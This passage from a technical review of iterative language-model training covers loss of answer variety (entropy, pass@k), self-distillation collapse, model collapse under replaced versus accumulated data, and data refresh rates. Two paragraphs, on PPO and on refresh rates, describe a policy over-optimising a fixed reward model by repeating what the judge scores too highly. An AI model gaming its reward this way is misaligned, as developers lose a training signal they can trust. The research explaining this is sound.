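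*TPMM-DPO* also limits the influence of a single bad round, but through the reference policy. Ordinary iterative DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. The third-round win rate was 31.6% when the reference was the average of the earlier models, and 38.8% when those models were given learned weights.

A developer who cannot afford new labels can still update the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it between stages on the original comparisons, using importance weights to emphasise responses that the current policy is likely to write. The reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers, and the policy reached a higher final reward than with standard PPO, which stopped improving early. But reweighting cannot add information about features missing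 from the original comparisons.

### Two ways to measure variety

One measure of variety is entropy, which for the next token is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens $v$. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.06. Researchers usually report the average over all the tokens in a set of responses.

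The other is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose model A solves every problem 30% of the time, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. B's pass@1 is 60% and A's is 30%, but with 16 attempts A reaches 99.7% while B stays at 60%. B is more useful to someone who wants one answer, but further self-training cannot directly teach it to solve the other 40% of the problems.

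### Why variety shrinks even with a perfect judge

Variety can disappear by chance. Suppose a model uses each of two equally good routes to a solution half the time, and the next model copies their frequencies from ten correct solutions. The ten split evenly only 25% of the time. Any imbalance carries over to the next round, and nothing restores the original proportions. On average, the probability that two answers use different routes falls by a tenth per round, from 50% to 17% after ten rounds.

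*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that repeated copying from a fixed number of samples eventually leaves a single answer, which survives by chance. Answers probably disappear more slowly in a language model, because it learns from many problems at once and does not copy each problem's answer frequencies separately.

In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the variety of a model's solutions over nine rounds of self-training, each with 500 updates. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on its own correct solutions to MATH problems, sampling 32 solutions per problem. Although the known answers provided a nearly perfect test of correctness, the share of distinct equations among the correct solutions fell sharply. The chance of finding several different correct solutions rose and then fell, and the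 chance of finding at least one ended close to that of a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Solutions stayed more varied when a second reward model also scored the individual steps. Zeng and colleagues suggest that filtering by the final answer alone favours similar lines of reasoning. Their method adjusts the sampling randomness and the reward threshold in every round, and with it pass@32 kept improving.

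When models judge their own answers, the gains can run out even sooner. *Mind the Gap* (2024) tested models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on school maths and found that, at every size, filtering had nearly stopped helping after two or three rounds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@$k$ rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports the same pattern with other models, although pass@$k$ fell only slightly for large $k$.

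These results suggest that the model is becoming better at choosing among answers it could already produce. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) tested this on problems that a model solved only after later rounds. Given enough attempts, the first-round model could solve nearly all of them.

### When entropy and pass@k disagree

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) measured entropy and pass rates while training a 7-billion-parameter model. During the first 160 updates (one pass over the data), entropy fell quickly. Pass@1 rose, but pass@$k$ at the largest $k$ fell sharply. Entropy then levelled off and both pass rates rose slowly, so in this case the early loss of variety did not prevent further improvement.

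The two measures do not always move together. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, using either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the shortest correct solution. The table gives averages over three training runs, with pass rates in percent:

| Training | Change in token entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
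|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | +0.028 | 57.1 | 91.0 | 97.2 |
| GRPO | −0.055 | 63.4 | 91.4 | 96.9 |

Pass@8 and pass@32 barely differ between the fine-tuned and GRPO models, although entropy moved in opposite directions. Some of the fine-tuned model's variety came from additional wrong answers, because it had become slightly less accurate than the starting model. But the correct solutions differed too, and those from GRPO had about 15% less variety in their three-word sequences. Pass@$k$ doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only whether a correct answer appears, not how many different ones there are.

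A loss of variety in a model's solutions can also show up in pass@$k$ but not in entropy. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites an experiment in which the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model still had higher token entropy than a GRPO-trained model with more varied solutions. A model can vary its wording while repeating the same approach, so developers should track both entropy and pass@$k$.

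A fall in pass@$k$ can also be small compared with the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on counting problems. Accuracy on one sampled answer rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, depending on the training problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 98.0% of 100 problems and the trained models about 96%, a difference that could be due to chance.

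### Keeping more kinds of answer

*DIVE* (2025) keeps samples from all earlier rounds in one pool and selects preference pairs for both quality and variety. This needs no extra sampling, but some of the answers are several rounds old. *Search-E1* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching. It instead ends a round of self-distillation when entropy falls below a threshold. Entropy was a useful warning sign there because it fell along with the variety of the searches.

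*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that selecting data with a single reward drives a model towards a narrow set of outputs. It proposes alternating between conflicting rewards, which could preserve answers that suit different people, whereas a single average score would favour only one kind of answer.

### When the student becomes a worse teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model that sees extra information, such as a summary of an earlier attempt at the task, and the student learns to match the teacher's outputs without that information. The trained student then becomes the next teacher, so if training makes it worse at using the extra information, the next round's targets also get worse.

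Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, studied this problem in language-model agents, which act step by step in an environment. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters over three cycles of 30 updates each. In each cycle, the current model attempted a set of tasks, wrote a summary of each attempt, and learned from a copy of itself that could read the summaries. They tested two existing methods, SDPO and OEL, with and without their own additions. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's success rates on unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based simulator, in percent:

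| Method | Before training | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 57.0 | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 57.0 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| OEL | 57.0 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

The two original methods, OEL and SDPO, both improved the model at first, but by the third cycle they had left it worse than before training. Two model sizes were each tested on three sets of tasks. OEL ended below its first-cycle result in all six cases, and SDPO did in five.

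ReSAIL makes two main changes. It trains the student on the steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most, which are 5% of the steps in the household tasks. It also penalises the student for moving away from the teacher when both are given the summary. This penalty, called retention, protects the skill that the next teacher will need.

To test this explanation, Jin and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter model the same tasks and summaries after every cycle. Without retention, its success rate with the summaries fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third, when the summaries no longer helped. With retention, the rate rose from 58.9% to 70.3%.

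However, a penalty on the student's behaviour without summaries worked almost as well. After three cycles, success without summaries was 45.6% with neither penalty, 65.9% with this ordinary penalty and 67.2% with retention. Much of the benefit may come from limiting how much the model changes in each cycle. The reported variation comes from testing the same trained models repeatedly, so it does not show how much results would differ between training runs.

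*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in agents that search the web. When the teacher saw the same lessons throughout a task, the third-round model answered prematurely 64% of the time. Giving the teacher only the lessons relevant to each step reduced this to zero. General principles also lasted better over several rounds than details of particular tasks.

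Chen, Yang and colleagues found that training on complete attempts by the teacher was more stable than having the teacher correct the student's own attempts. This seems to contradict the usual advice to train on a model's own answers. Once the student has made a mistake, the teacher can only suggest the next move from a bad position, whereas a complete attempt by the teacher shows how to avoid the mistake. But when they switched to complete attempts, they also changed the loss from the KL divergence of the student from the teacher to that of the teacher from the student, so the source of the data may not explain the whole difference. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that the student-from-teacher divergence caused entropy to collapse, because each less varied student became a less varied teacher. Complete attempts by the teacher also require more interaction with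 the environment, which is impractical for some developers.

### Replacing or accumulating data

Research on model collapse studies what happens when successive models train on earlier models' output. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) distinguishes replacing the data in each round from accumulating it. If the data is replaced, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, whereas accumulation also keeps the original human data and the output of all earlier models.

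A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose each model estimates an average from $n$ data points with variance $\sigma^2$, and then generates $n$ new points around its estimate. If the new points replace the old ones, each round adds an independent error of the same size. If they accumulate, the new points make up an ever smaller share of the data, so round $i$ moves the estimate only $1/i$ as far. After $T$ rounds, counting the original data as the first, the expected squared errors are

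$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,T, \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the original error by 100, while accumulation has increased it by less than two thirds.

Another remedy is to enlarge the sample each round. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that this can limit the damage from replacement but cannot make later models better than the first. In the example, doubling the sample every round keeps the error below twice its original size. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found a similar advantage in practice, even when a reward model filtered the data. Performance improved and then declined when the amount of data per round stayed constant, but generally kept rising when the amount grew, although some runs declined after very extensive fine-tuning.

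*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but it also constructs models that collapse severely even with accumulation. According to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), most earlier theory assumes that no new human data arrive after the start.

These results apply only partly to iterative alignment because they describe copying without a judge. Copying alone does not improve a model, but a judge's feedback can. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, replacing the old preference data did not cause collapse because the gold model supplied new information in every round. Accumulating the data still helped because it gave the reward model more labels to learn from.

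Copying also does not consistently push a model towards a particular trait. When *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* repeatedly trained models on documents written by their predecessors, a trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. Each cycle restarted from the initial model, which also limited how much a trait could build up.

### What a shorter refresh interval changes

Refreshing the data more often keeps the responses close to the current model, which can prevent collapse from stale data and slow the loss of variety. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared runs that used the same amount of data per update. Entropy collapsed early when the model made two or four updates on each batch of new responses, but not when it made one. The single-update runs also ended with higher scores. Generating four times as many responses at once did not help when the model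 still made four updates before the next refresh.

Refreshing the data at every update does not always preserve variety, since entropy also fell in the online maths runs of Lanchantin and colleagues. It also makes one common remedy, raising the upper clipping limit, ineffective. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) explains that a higher limit helps by keeping more of the updates that increase entropy. Clipping has no effect with a single update per batch, so developers need another way to control entropy.

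In the example with two solution routes, how often the developer refreshes the data has little effect on how much variety the model loses by chance, as long as the total amount of data stays the same. Suppose the developer splits the samples across ten refreshes and moves the model a tenth as far each time. Each batch is noisier but has less influence, so the expected total loss of variety is about the same as with a single large batch. The model would lose far more variety if it moved the full distance on each of the ten small batches.

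Generating new responses does not correct the errors of a fixed judge, such as a reward model. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, PPO kept generating new responses, but the policy still over-optimised the reward model. The improvement in later rounds required new labels and a retrained reward model. If the judge stays the same, refreshing the responses more often can speed up over-optimisation, because the policy gets more chances to find and repeat whatever the judge scores too highly. In an experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai with very noisy labels, iterative DPO got worse in every round.

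Self-distillation can also fail when the responses are fresh. OEL generated new student responses at every update, while SDPO reused responses from the start of each cycle, and both collapsed. How often the student becomes the teacher matters for these methods. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, a teacher that changed along with the student could cause entropy to collapse, so updating the teacher more often can cause this failure sooner.
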